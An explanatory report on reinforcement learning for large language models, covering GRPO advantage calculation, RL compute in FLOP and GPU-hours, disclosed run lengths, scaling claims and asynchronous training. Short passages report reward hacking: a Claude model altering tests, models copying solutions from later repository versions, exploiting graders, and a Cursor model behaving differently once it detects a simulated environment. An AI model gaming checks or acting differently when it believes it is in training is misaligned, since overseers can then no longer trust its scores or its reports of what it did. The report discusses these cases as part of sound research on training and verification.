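# Long reinforcement-learning runs on frontier AI models, and how compute, data and environments are said to produce capability

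## What happens during reinforcement learning on a language model?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer program by trial and error, using scores for its attempts. Researchers used it to build the systems that mastered chess and Go. AI companies now also apply it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, after those models have learned to predict text. The model works through a mathematics problem or edits a piece of software, a checking program scores the result, and the training system adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

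In the earlier stage, pretraining, the training system feeds the model a very large body of text, cut into tokens (words or fragments of words), and has it predict each token from the ones before. It then adjusts the weights to give the actual next token a higher probability. Nobody has to grade the predictions, because the text contains the right answer at every position. The result is the base model. The Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained one such model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on 14.8 trillion tokens. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) describes the many later techniques as mostly "harnessing" what pretraining produces.

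Unlike pretraining, RL gives the model no existing text to copy, so the model writes its own training material. It usually receives a score only once, at the end of an attempt that may run to tens of thousands of tokens. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour and Assuncao, 2026) points out that every update changes the model, which makes earlier attempts out of date, so the training system has to keep generating new ones, whereas pretraining uses a fixed dataset.

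RL with automatically checkable rewards became prominent in 2024 with OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI did not disclose how it trained o1. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) described its training in enough detail for outsiders to study the method.

### A task, its environment and its verifier

Suppose a company wants its model to get better at fixing software. It takes a repository, meaning a project's code and its history, in which a function miscounts the days in a leap year. The task consists of the repository as it was before anyone fixed the bug, an instruction describing the fault, and a set of tests that the model cannot see. The environment consists of an operating system, the files, and a command line through which the model can read, change and run code. When the model ends its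 attempt, the verifier runs the hidden tests on the edited code and returns a reward, say 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. The whole attempt, including the reasoning, commands and final edit, is one rollout. The pass rate is the share of rollouts that succeed.

DeepSeek used about 8,000 problems of roughly this kind, drawn from real bug reports on the code-hosting site GitHub. Hiding the tests matters because a model that can edit them can earn the reward more easily that way than by fixing the bug. Patel and AJ (2025) report in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet altered test cases instead of improving its code, which researchers call reward hacking. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at startups that build environments, also heard of models looking up the solution in later versions of the same repository.

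Mathematics tasks need a simpler setup. The verifier compares the model's final answer with a reference answer, and there is often little or no environment because the model uses no tools. Designers still choose tasks that the verifier can check. DeepSeek left out proofs because it was too hard to check automatically whether they were correct. For work with no clear test of correctness, such as writing, a second language model can score the output, usually against a rubric. Guo and colleagues didn't use learned graders for reasoning tasks because they had seen models exploit such graders in large-scale runs. They did use them for general helpfulness and safety. R1's last RL stage ran for 1,700 steps, and they included rewards based on human preferences only in the final 400.

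People in the industry use the word "environment" loosely. Barber and Denain note that an imitation spreadsheet program might support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often holds exactly one. They add that some people call each of these an environment, while others reserve the word for a whole collection of them. Two companies that report the same number of environments can therefore have very different amounts of training material.

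### One training step

The best-documented version of the loop is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind R1. One step goes like this, with DeepSeek's settings for R1-Zero, the version of R1 that it trained by RL directly from the base model:

1. The training system draws a batch of tasks, 32 questions in this case.
2. The current model attempts each question 16 times. It picks its tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ. That makes 512 rollouts, each up to 32,768 tokens long (65,536 late in the run).
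3. The verifier scores every rollout.
4. The system compares each rollout with the others on the same question and computes its advantage, a number for how much better or worse than the group it did.
5. The system updates the weights, making the tokens of above-average rollouts more likely and those of below-average rollouts less likely. Then it draws the next batch.

DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million rollouts. R1-Zero's pass rate on the 2024 problems of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. In practice, the company generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and spread them over 16 updates, so most updates used attempts from a slightly older version of the model.

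The leading American laboratories have not disclosed how closely they follow this recipe. Patel and AJ expect them to stay with variants of an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which usually trains a second model to predict the reward and compares each attempt's score with that prediction. Both methods use the same cycle of draw, attempt, score and update.

The advantage in GRPO is a short formula. For rollout *i* in a group of *G* rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G:

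advantageᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

If two of eight attempts succeed, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero, so the update moves probability from the failures to the successes. Scoring failures as −1 instead of 0 would change nothing, since the division cancels the scale. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the convention for the standard deviation matters slightly. Dividing by seven instead of eight inside the square root gives +1.62 and −0.54.

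Rare successes count for more. If one attempt in eight succeeds, it gets an advantage of +2.65, while each failure gets only −0.38. Dividing by the standard deviation is somewhat disputed. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), dividing gives extra weight to questions on which the attempts hardly differ, while not dividing gives less weight to questions that the model almost always fails, which may be where it has most to learn. When the advantages are added up ignoring their signs, a group with one success in eight has 66% of the weight of an evenly split group with division, and 44% without it. The choice seems to matter little in practice. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) compared division within the group, division across the whole batch and no division, and found similar performance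 from all three.

If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by it.) The model learns nothing from such a group, although generating its eight rollouts takes as much compute as generating any others. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which describes an openly released training system, reports that the number of questions with a perfect score keeps rising during a run, which shrinks the useful part of each batch. The system discards these groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full of groups with mixed results. A task is thus useful only while the model solves it on some attempts but not others, so how long a run can usefully continue depends on the difficulty of its tasks.

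The update is crude because every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. If the model took a wrong turn, noticed, and still reached the right answer, the update reinforces the wrong turn along with the recovery, and only comparison over very many rollouts can separate the two. To keep any one batch from changing the model too much, GRPO computes the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one and stops reinforcing the token once that ratio leaves a set range. With the common limit of 20%, a token that had a probability of 0.01 gets no further reinforcement above 0.012. Yu and colleagues found this too tight for unlikely tokens. The model's attempts at some questions became nearly identical, which left little to compare, so they raised the upper limit to 28%. DeepSeek also penalised the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself, and replaced that copy with the latest version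 every 400 steps. Yu and colleagues dropped the penalty, arguing that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it began.

### Counting the compute

RL compute is the computation used to produce rollouts and update weights. It can be measured in FLOP (the number of elementary arithmetic operations) or in GPU-hours (the number of chips multiplied by the hours they are in use), and RL looks different depending on which measure is used.

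The number of FLOP can be estimated from the size of the model. Generating a token takes about one multiplication and one addition for each active parameter, which is a weight the model uses for that token. (DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion at a time.) Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts each such pair as two operations, so generation takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. Training on a token takes about 6, because it also involves working backwards through the network to calculate how each weight should change. A rollout of 10,000 tokens on DeepSeek's model therefore takes about 7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to generate and 2.2 × 10¹⁵ to train on. These figures leave out the compute used to look back over earlier text, which is unusually high in this design. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* estimates that it doubles the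 compute needed for generation at an average length of 4,000 tokens.

Generation usually takes up most of the GPU-hours, even though it is the smaller part on this rough count. A model generates one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch the weights from memory again for each one. *SortedRL* (2026) explains that memory speed therefore limits the speed of generation and leaves much of the arithmetic capacity idle. Learning from a finished rollout is faster because the chip can process all its tokens together. In synchronous training, the update also waits for the whole batch, so a few slow rollouts can leave most of the hardware idle. In one step that *EfficientRollout* (2026) timed on a model with 8 billion parameters, half of the rollouts finished within 10 seconds and 99% within 30, but the last took about 123.

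The measured share of a training step spent on rollouts varies, and rollout length seems to explain much of the variation. *EfficientRollout* recorded 58% to 71% on a model with 7 billion parameters. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 84% for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model with rollouts capped at 16,000 tokens, and more than 95% with caps of 32,000 or above. Khatri and colleagues ran generation and learning at the same time on separate GPUs, and used 64 of their 80 GPUs for generation.

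To get from FLOP to GPU-hours one needs the chip's utilisation, the share of its peak speed that it really achieves:

GPU-hours = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600)

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume rather than measure GPU utilisation, using 15% to 35% for pretraining and 5% to 20% for RL. Their appendix uses a lower range for RL, 1% to 10%. On the simple count above, a step of 512 rollouts at 10,000 tokens each takes about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. On the H800 chips that DeepSeek used, at the peak speed Denain and Wu take for them, that is 1.4 GPU-hours at 30% utilisation and 4.3 at 10%. RL is therefore larger relative to pretraining when measured in GPU-hours than in FLOP, so a claim that a company used some fraction of its pretraining compute on RL means little without the unit. Neither unit covers the environments,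 most of which run on servers without GPUs, according to Patel and AJ.

### The scaling law of pretraining

Companies spend compute on this scale more readily when they can forecast what it will buy, and for pretraining they can. The measure is the pretraining loss: how badly the base model predicts text that it has not seen, with lower values being better. Over a wide range the loss follows a simple law:

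L = A · C^(−α) + E

Here L is the loss and C is the compute. E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to smaller runs. If α were 0.05, for instance, each tenfold increase in compute would cut the removable part, L − E, by about 11%. A laboratory can therefore train a few cheap models, fit the curve, and estimate the loss of an expensive model before paying for it. Losses are comparable only when they are measured on the same text. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), the losses that OpenAI published for 13 of its base models in November 2026 were all measured on one fixed sample from its own code.

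RL had nothing this settled when Khatri and colleagues looked for an equivalent in 2025, and they called its methodology "more art than science". They measured the pass rate on held-out tasks, which cannot exceed 100%, and fitted it with an S-shaped curve that levels off.

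## How long and how large are the runs, and what is claimed for them?

DeepSeek's training of R1-Zero, the best-documented large RL run, took only about eight days on 512 H800 chips. That is roughly 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the 2.66 million GPU-hours DeepSeek had spent pretraining the base model. Companies have since reported much larger runs, usually in much less detail, and people in the industry now speak of RL runs that last for months.

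### The public record

Most of the figures come from the companies' own announcements, and outsiders have added others. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) compares RL with pretraining for three models whose developers published hardware and durations. For companies that published neither, *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) gives estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis without showing the calculations. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues) describes a run at the start-up Prime Intellect in enough detail for readers to work out its length.

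| Model | RL run | RL compared with pretraining | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (January 2025) | about 8 days on 512 H800s | 3.75% of GPU-hours | company statement |
| OpenAI o3 (April 2025) | undisclosed | undisclosed; ten times the training compute of o1 | company statement |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | undisclosed | under 5% at launch | outside estimate, Kourabi and Patel |
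| xAI Grok 4 (July 2025) | undisclosed | about equal; ten times the RL compute of Grok 3 | company statement |
| INTELLECT-3 (November 2025) | about 10 days on 480 H200s | unknown; another company pretrained the base model | calculated from figures in Senghaas and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | undisclosed | over 10%, for all training after pretraining | company statement |
| Qwen models (as of January 2026) | undisclosed | about 5% | outside estimate, Kourabi and Patel |
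| Cursor Composer 1.5 (February 2026) | undisclosed | over 100% | company statement |
| Reflection AI Beam (October 2026) | 4 weeks on about 10,500 GB300s | over 170% of GPU-hours | company figures, ratio by Lambert |
| Inkling 2 Small (November 2026) | 9 days on 2,048 GPUs | about 400% of GPU-hours | company figures, partly estimated by Lambert |

The ratio has risen from about 4% to well over 100% in less than two years. The increase is probably real, since it appears in figures from several companies that had no reason to coordinate, but the numbers are hard to compare. OpenAI's tenfold figure refers to training compute, and the company did not say how much of that was RL. DeepSeek's figure for V3.2 includes training on worked examples. A high ratio can also reflect a pretraining stage that used little compute. Thinking Machines pretrained its Inkling 2 Small model in under three days,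 and Lambert had to estimate how many chips that took.

The comparison between RL and pretraining also depends on whether compute is measured in GPU-hours or operations. Beam's RL took about 7.1 million GPU-hours, and its pretraining took less than 4.1 million. But if the chips ran at 25% of their peak speed in pretraining and 12.5% in RL, the midpoints of the ranges that Denain and Wu assume, then RL used only about 0.85 times as many operations as pretraining, or a little more if pretraining took well under four weeks.

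There is disagreement over how far chip time and arithmetic have to diverge. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Cursor's Composer 2, calls it a "myth" that RL spends far more compute on generating rollouts than on learning from them. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a podcast transcript, he blames poorly optimised open-source software for the impression. By his arithmetic, generation should need only a third as many GPUs as learning. Prime Intellect, however, gave 44 machines to generation and 16 to learning, because that split produced the best throughput. Cassano's ratio is a theoretical limit, and Cursor has an interest in presenting its own software as efficient, but the ratio suggests that RL's low utilisation is partly an engineering problem that companies can reduce.

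Rollouts also take more GPU time than they used to. Reflection AI reported more than 100 million rollouts for Beam, about 19 times as many as for R1-Zero, but used about 70 times as many GPU-hours. Beam therefore completed roughly 14 rollouts per GPU-hour, compared with about 53 for R1-Zero, even though it uses fewer parameters per token and ran on much faster chips. This is probably because Beam's rollouts were longer or spent more time using tools.

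### What "months of RL" can mean

A "long reinforcement-learning (RL) run" can mean one unbroken run, a series of runs that build on one another, or all of a company's RL work. The evidence for the three is very uneven.

The length of INTELLECT-3's RL run is easy to confuse with the length of the whole project. Prime Intellect worked on the model for two months with 512 H200 GPUs, but that time also included two rounds of training on worked examples and several trial experiments. The RL run used 480 of the GPUs and took about 1,500 seconds per step, and the published curves end at around 600 steps. That comes to a little over 10 days, about 120,000 GPU-hours and 2.5 million rollouts. In GPU-hours, the run was only slightly larger than R1-Zero's. Interruptions may have made it take longer than 10 days, since Senghaas and colleagues mention runs of several weeks on the cluster and crashes several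 days into experiments.

The longest single run in the table is Beam's, at four weeks. Lambert says that big runs across the industry use more than 10,000 GPUs for "weeks at a time". None of these disclosures documents an unbroken run of several months. OpenAI, Anthropic or Google may well have done such runs, but they do not publish durations or chip counts, and the public evidence is thin.

A series of runs can easily reach that length. Cursor built Composer 1.5 by extending RL on the same pretrained model as Composer 1. Kourabi and Patel believe that OpenAI went much further, using GPT-4o's base model for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so that "post-training and scaling up RL compute alone" drove 18 months of progress. If they are right, OpenAI applied RL to that base model over a long period, though not necessarily continuously. It could have started each model's RL from the previous model's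 checkpoint, a saved copy of its weights, or gone back to the base model each time with better tasks.

Some developers also run RL in parallel. Lambert describes a method that Xiaomi introduced with its model MiMo-V2-Flash and that DeepSeek and others have adopted. The developer uses RL to train several copies of a model, each in its own domain such as mathematics or coding, and then trains one final model to imitate these specialists, using attempts that the final model makes itself. If five specialists each train for three weeks, the developer completes fifteen weeks of RL in three weeks, and the final model goes through none of those runs.

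The largest figures are for RL as an ongoing programme. A SemiAnalysis chart that Lambert reproduces puts RL and other post-training at 5% of the combined compute of Anthropic and OpenAI in early 2024 and 55% in late 2026, while pretraining falls from 67% to 7%. The later quarters are estimates. These are shares of all the compute the two companies use, including what they use to serve users. A company's RL work also includes experiments and discarded runs as well as the runs behind released models, so the 55% does not measure the size of a single run.

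The boundaries of a run can be loose. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, which implies that it had several RL efforts under way and could stop them separately. Cursor spread the RL run for Composer 2 over four clusters around the world, and also used the GPUs that served its previous model when few people were using that model. Each training step took 5 to 15 minutes, after which Cursor had to send the changed weights to the other clusters. Multiplying the number of chips by the number of days gives only a rough idea of the size of a run organised like this.

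### Anthropic's ceiling of 10²⁶ operations

Anthropic has not disclosed how long its RL runs last, but in December 2026 it said that most of the Claude models it released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports this figure from an article by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. The figure appears to include RL, so it would also limit the size of those models' RL runs. Kaplan's article, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), calls RL the "second stage of training", and *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), by the LessWrong user backslashN, links to a clarification by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, cited here second-hand, that the figure covers post-training and RL.

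The word "most" allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more.

Pretraining DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, counting 6 operations per active parameter per token. Anthropic's ceiling of 10²⁶ operations, which covers both pretraining and RL, is about 30 times that. If RL used half of the 10²⁶ operations on 10,000 H800s running at 10% of their peak speed, the run would last about 19 months. This is not an estimate of what Anthropic did, since newer chips would make the run several times shorter and many models used considerably less compute. It only shows that an RL run can last several months on a modest number of operations, because RL uses chips so inefficiently.

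### The claim in five premises

It is clear enough that companies are spending more on RL. The claim that capability will keep growing as they do is stronger, and it takes five premises to get there:

1. Performance on the trained tasks rises predictably with RL compute.
2. The supply of tasks can keep pace with the compute.
3. Training in more environments makes a model's skills more general.
4. The gains carry over to real work.
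5. Companies can afford the next multiplication of compute.

Each of these claims can fail while the others hold. If suitable tasks run out, extra compute goes into rollouts from which the model learns nothing. If skills stay narrow, RL still works, but a company has to build environments for every kind of job it wants the model to do. And a model can improve predictably on its training tasks without becoming more useful.

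When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it argued that performance grows predictably with RL compute, and published a graph on which the model's accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition rose steadily as compute increased on a logarithmic scale. In this pattern, called log-linear growth, each multiplication of compute by the same factor adds the same amount of performance. With o3, OpenAI reported that roughly ten times more training compute had still brought clear gains. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that Anthropic saw the same log-linear pattern on a wide variety of RL tasks beyond mathematics contests.

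Log-linear growth cannot continue forever on a test with a maximum score, and the S-shaped curves of Khatri and colleagues do level off. However, the middle of an S-shaped curve looks very much like log-linear growth, so a graph that stops early fits both. INTELLECT-3's scores, for example, were still rising when the run ended, and Senghaas and colleagues took this as a sign that more RL would bring more improvement. But its score on the 2024 AIME problems stayed between about 86% and 91% during the run, and a gain of a few points over 600 steps is weak evidence of what another 6,000 would do.

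Broader statements tend not to distinguish between scores on trained tasks, general ability and useful work. For example, Kourabi and Patel write that "major capability gains are coming from ramping RL compute", and the company Reflection AI says it believes that "reinforcement learning at scale will unlock the next frontier of capability".

### Mechanize's "GPT-3 moment"

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the most explicit argument about tasks and generality in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*. They work at Mechanize, a company that builds RL environments, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion. They start with GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Before GPT-3, developers usually pretrained a model on general text and then fine-tuned it for each task. Given a few examples in its prompt, GPT-3 could handle many new tasks, often better than the fine-tuned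 models, mainly because it was larger and trained on more text.

Barnett and colleagues think RL in 2025 was where language models had been before GPT-3. Companies trained models on a small number of environments, and the resulting skills failed outside them. They expect that training across thousands of diverse environments will produce models that adapt quickly to entirely new tasks.

Barnett and colleagues then estimate how much work this requires, measured by how long the tasks would take a person, using DeepSeek's R1 as the reference point. They estimate that R1 was trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems of five minutes each, or around six years of uninterrupted human work, and that its RL training used 6 × 10²³ operations. An RL run with as much compute as a frontier model's pretraining would use about 6 × 10²⁶ operations, a thousand times as many. If the developer goes through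 the tasks as many times as DeepSeek did, with the same number of attempts each time, it needs a thousand times as many tasks, or 6,000 years of work. Barnett and colleagues give 10,000 years as the order of magnitude. On the estimates they cite, that is comparable to all the labour that went into Windows Server 2008 or the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*.

Both inputs look too high given what DeepSeek published later. R1's RL took about 0.14 million GPU-hours. Even at the full peak speed assumed earlier for the H800, that allows only 5 × 10²³ operations, and at 5% to 20% utilisation it allows between 2.5 × 10²² and 10²³. DeepSeek also lists only about 90,000 reasoning and coding tasks for RL. The 600,000 figure matches the number of worked reasoning examples it used in a separate stage. At five minutes each, 90,000 tasks amount to about ten months of human work. The two errors affect the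 result in opposite directions and nearly cancel. The corrected inputs give between 5,000 and 20,000 years.

The order of magnitude still holds, but only if future runs resemble R1's. A developer that makes twice as many attempts at each task needs half as many tasks to use the same compute. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that they have little data on how this will change. The target was also a projection about future runs. According to Kaplan, most Claude models of 2026 used less than a sixth of 6 × 10²⁶ operations for pretraining and RL combined.

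Nobody could write 10,000 years' worth of tasks by hand at a reasonable cost, and Kourabi and Patel agree that developers must build most RL tasks from scratch with a lot of labour. Mechanize proposes what it calls replication training, in which the model receives a detailed specification of an existing piece of software and must write a program that behaves identically. The verifier compares the two programs' behaviour. The tasks start with simple command-line tools and move on to websites, professional software and games. The approach is attractive because the world already contains a huge amount of software, much as it contained a huge amount of text when pretraining began, and because such long tasks require a model to follow instructions exactly and recover from its own mistakes.

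The essay lists several weaknesses in the plan. Good tests take a lot of engineering work to write, which offsets some of the labour that replication was meant to save. Programmers also rarely copy a program exactly. Barnett and colleagues doubt that the method would lead to full automation, because a model that can write complex software to a precise design may still be poor at management or at planning outside software.

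### Generality, real work and cost

Mechanize argues for generality by analogy, and Amodei made a similar analogy in the February interview. He compared RL's expansion from mathematics to code and then to many other tasks with the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, when OpenAI switched from training on a narrow collection of text to a broad sample of the web and the model began to generalise. The analogy has a gap, because web text covers an enormous range of subjects without anyone having planned it, while RL environments cover what developers chose to build and could find a way to score.

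By number of environments alone, developers have already reached the scale that Barnett and colleagues had in mind. Anthropic says it has thousands of RL environments, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Lambert gives a figure of about a million for large runs. The two figures may be counting different things, since people use the word "environment" loosely, but both are far larger than the handful of narrow environments that the Mechanize essay criticized. Experiments could therefore now test whether models trained on them have become correspondingly more general. The quality of the environments matters too. The same report adds that Anthropic has evidence that defective environments contributed to some recent incidents in which AI systems misbehaved.

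Kourabi and Patel credit RL with making models more usable in office programs such as Excel and PowerPoint, and think that bought environments did much to improve two Chinese models, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. But they do not expect this to lead directly to automation. They think models are more likely, at least in the near term, to assist people than replace them in professional work such as software engineering or consulting. They also note that websites can block AI agents, which more training will not fix.

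Another problem, according to Cassano, is that Cursor's model can sometimes tell during RL that it is working in a simulation of a user's computer. It then behaves differently and tries tricks that earn a higher reward there. When this happens, a rising score partly measures how well the model has learned the simulation. Cursor therefore makes its environments resemble a real user's computer as closely as possible.

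Companies could afford the large increases in RL they reported in 2025 mainly because they started from so little. Barnett and colleagues argued that year that a company could raise RL to the level of pretraining without adding much to its total bill. The argument was sound at the time. R1's RL used about 5% as much chip time as pretraining, so ten times more RL would have raised total chip time by only 43%. For a model like Beam, with RL at 1.7 times pretraining, the same tenfold increase would multiply the total by almost seven.

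For now, companies can still expand their compute by buying more of the available chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used around 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. This has let them increase their compute faster than the world's supply has grown. Once they hold most of the supply, their compute can grow only about as fast as the world produces chips, and each further tenfold increase in RL compute would take longer.

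## Why does a run take months, and when does it pay to stop?

The RL runs with disclosed lengths lasted between eight days and four weeks and used from about 500 to more than 10,000 chips. Adding chips does not shorten a run in proportion, because the training steps have to happen in order. Each update changes the model, and the next update needs rollouts from the changed model or a slightly older version. The model also writes each rollout one token at a time, since every token depends on the ones before it. Extra chips allow more rollouts at once, but beyond a certain point they do little to speed up any single one.

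### The arithmetic of sequential steps

In a fully synchronous run, every step waits for a fresh batch of rollouts, so the longest rollout in each batch sets a minimum time for the step. Suppose a model generates 50 tokens a second, though real speeds depend on the model, the chips and how many rollouts share a chip. A rollout of 32,768 tokens, DeepSeek's limit for most of R1-Zero's training, then takes about 11 minutes. The longest run by Khatri and colleagues had 7,400 steps. If each step in a run of that length had to wait for one 32,768-token rollout, generation alone would take at least 56 days. Agents that use tools can be much slower. If the longest rollout in each batch takes three hours, 1,000 steps take at least 125 days.

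DeepSeek avoided most of this wait by using each round of rollouts for 16 updates, so its 10,400 steps needed only 650 rounds of generation. Over eight days, that is about 18 minutes per round, including the updates.

Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025), in *PipelineRL*, explain the limit by writing the speed of learning as a product:

reward gained per hour = reward gained per rollout × rollouts per hour

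Adding chips can raise only the second factor, and only up to a point. A GPU generates efficiently when it works on many rollouts at once. Piché and colleagues found that, with a 7-billion-parameter model on one H100, throughput rose almost in proportion to the number of simultaneous rollouts up to about 128. If a developer doubles the number of GPUs so that each handles 32 rollouts instead of 64, each GPU's throughput therefore falls by almost half, and the wait barely shortens.

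The developer could use the extra GPUs for a larger batch instead. Averaging over more rollouts makes each update less noisy, so the model may need fewer updates. But the noise falls only with the square root of the batch size, so halving the noise takes four times as many rollouts. A larger batch is also more likely to include a very slow rollout. If one rollout in a hundred is that slow, a batch of 64 has a 47% chance of containing at least one, and a batch of 512 has a 99% chance.

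### Learning from stale rollouts

Most large systems now overlap generation and learning. In this asynchronous RL, some GPUs generate rollouts continuously while others update the weights, so by the time a rollout reaches the learning GPUs, the model has moved on by a few updates. The number of updates is the rollout's lag, or staleness. If a developer accepts a lag of at most *k* updates, no more than *k* updates can take place while a rollout is in progress. For a run whose batches regularly include the longest rollouts, this gives a new minimum:

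run time ≥ number of steps × duration of the longest rollouts / *k*

With *k* = 8, the 56 days above become 7, and the 125 days become about 16.

How much lag a run can tolerate depends on the set-up. Khatri and colleagues got their best results with a limit of eight steps. Taylor and Taylor (2026), two leaders of the RL company General Reasoning, say in their talk *Scaling to Long Horizons* that eight steps is normally acceptable in their experience. Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026) allowed 16 steps in two of the test runs in *RL Systems Mind the Gap*. When Piché and colleagues reused each round of rollouts for multiple updates, training was stable at 32 updates per round and diverged at 64.

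PipelineRL, the method Piché and colleagues propose, sends new weights to the generating GPUs in the middle of a rollout. Generation pauses briefly and continues with the updated model, so the beginning of a rollout comes from older weights than the end. The stored intermediate results for the earlier tokens also come from the old weights. Piché and colleagues trained a model on 17,000 mathematics problems with 128 GPUs and reached the same reward about twice as fast as a conventional system with 32 updates per round. They partly estimated the conventional system's speed from smaller tests, so the factor of two is approximate. Doubling the number of chips, with everything else unchanged, also doubles how far the earliest tokens lag behind the current weights.

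Stale rollouts are a problem because the update is supposed to reflect what the current model would do. The standard correction, importance sampling, weights each rollout by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. This ratio can become very large over long rollouts. If the current model gives each of 10,000 tokens a probability 0.1% higher than the old model did, the ratio is 1.001^10,000, or about 22,000. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) links such large ratios to noisier updates. Developers usually cap the ratio, which limits the noise but leaves the correction incomplete. Piché and colleagues capped it at 5 in their experiments.

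The effective sample size measures the loss from using stale rollouts. It is the number of fresh rollouts that would be as useful as the weighted stale ones. If four rollouts have weights of 1, 1, 1 and 5, their effective sample size is (1 + 1 + 1 + 5)² / (1 + 1 + 1 + 25), or about 2.3. PipelineRL had a higher maximum lag than any of the conventional runs, but its effective sample size was similar to that of a run with only eight updates per round. The maximum lag can therefore make a run look worse than it is, because many tokens in each rollout are much fresher than the first.

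*DORA* (2026), which describes another asynchronous system, reports almost no loss of quality from mild staleness. Fresh rollouts succeeded 58.9% of the time and rollouts one version old 55.6%, but the difference nearly disappeared among problems of similar difficulty. Harder problems take longer to answer, so their rollouts are more likely to be in progress when the weights change. The comparison is useful evidence that raw pass rates can mislead, but weaker evidence that staleness is harmless, because it measures the quality of the rollouts and the concern is what the model learns from them.

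Rollouts also become stale after they are finished, while they wait in a queue. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates this staleness from the kind that builds up during generation, and warns that higher throughput does not necessarily bring faster improvement. A developer can shorten the queue, but this does not reduce the time needed to generate each rollout.

### Idle chips and mismatched software

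Even asynchronous systems leave many chips idle. Chen and colleagues trained open models on coding tasks with open-source software and found that generation was the bottleneck in every run they describe. In one run on 256 GPUs, the GPUs used for learning were idle 30% of the time. The system started more rollouts than it needed and, once it had a full batch, discarded the unfinished ones, which were 60% of the total. The discarded rollouts were presumably longer than average, so the model may have had less practice on the problems that need the most work.

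In another run, the learning GPUs were idle 74% of the time, partly because the tasks were too easy. On average, the model solved 55% of the problems on every attempt, so it could learn nothing from them. Its tool calls also rose from 20 to 51 per rollout, and each rollout took longer. In a third run, one rollout lasted 7,500 seconds, just over two hours. When the team raised the number of simultaneous rollouts to 960, some of the isolated virtual computers in which the model works took an hour to start. Laboratories with large engineering teams probably waste less time, though they do not publish comparable measurements.

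Some systems save an unfinished rollout and continue it in a later batch. With a coding agent, they must also save the state of the virtual computer, including the files the agent has changed.

Using separate software for generation and learning creates another difficulty. The two programs round numbers slightly differently, so they give the same token slightly different probabilities. Even a rollout from the current model then looks as if it came from a slightly older version. When Khatri and colleagues used more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, the pass rate at which their fitted curve levelled off rose from 52% to 61%.

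The mismatch is worse in mixture-of-experts models, according to *The Hitchhiker’s Guide to Frontier Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, 2026), a set of slides from the start-up Periodic Labs. These models send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, and a tiny numerical difference can change which ones they use. The slides describe a fault in a low-level GPU routine that made the mismatch four times worse for Kimi-K2, a very large open model. Periodic Labs has the learning software reuse the subnetwork choices made during generation, which complicates the software and adds work during learning. The company also ignores the tokens with the largest mismatch, usually fewer than 0.02% of all tokens. A developer who misses such a fault may have to return to an earlier checkpoint if the run becomes unstable, and lose days of training.

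### How long do rollouts last now?

The minimum run time grows in proportion to the length of the longest rollouts, so a developer who moves from mathematics problems to agent tasks can expect much longer runs. In the run with the two-hour rollout, Chen and colleagues limited each rollout to 128,000 tokens, about twice DeepSeek's final limit for R1-Zero. Even so, 3% to 8% of the rollouts reached that limit.

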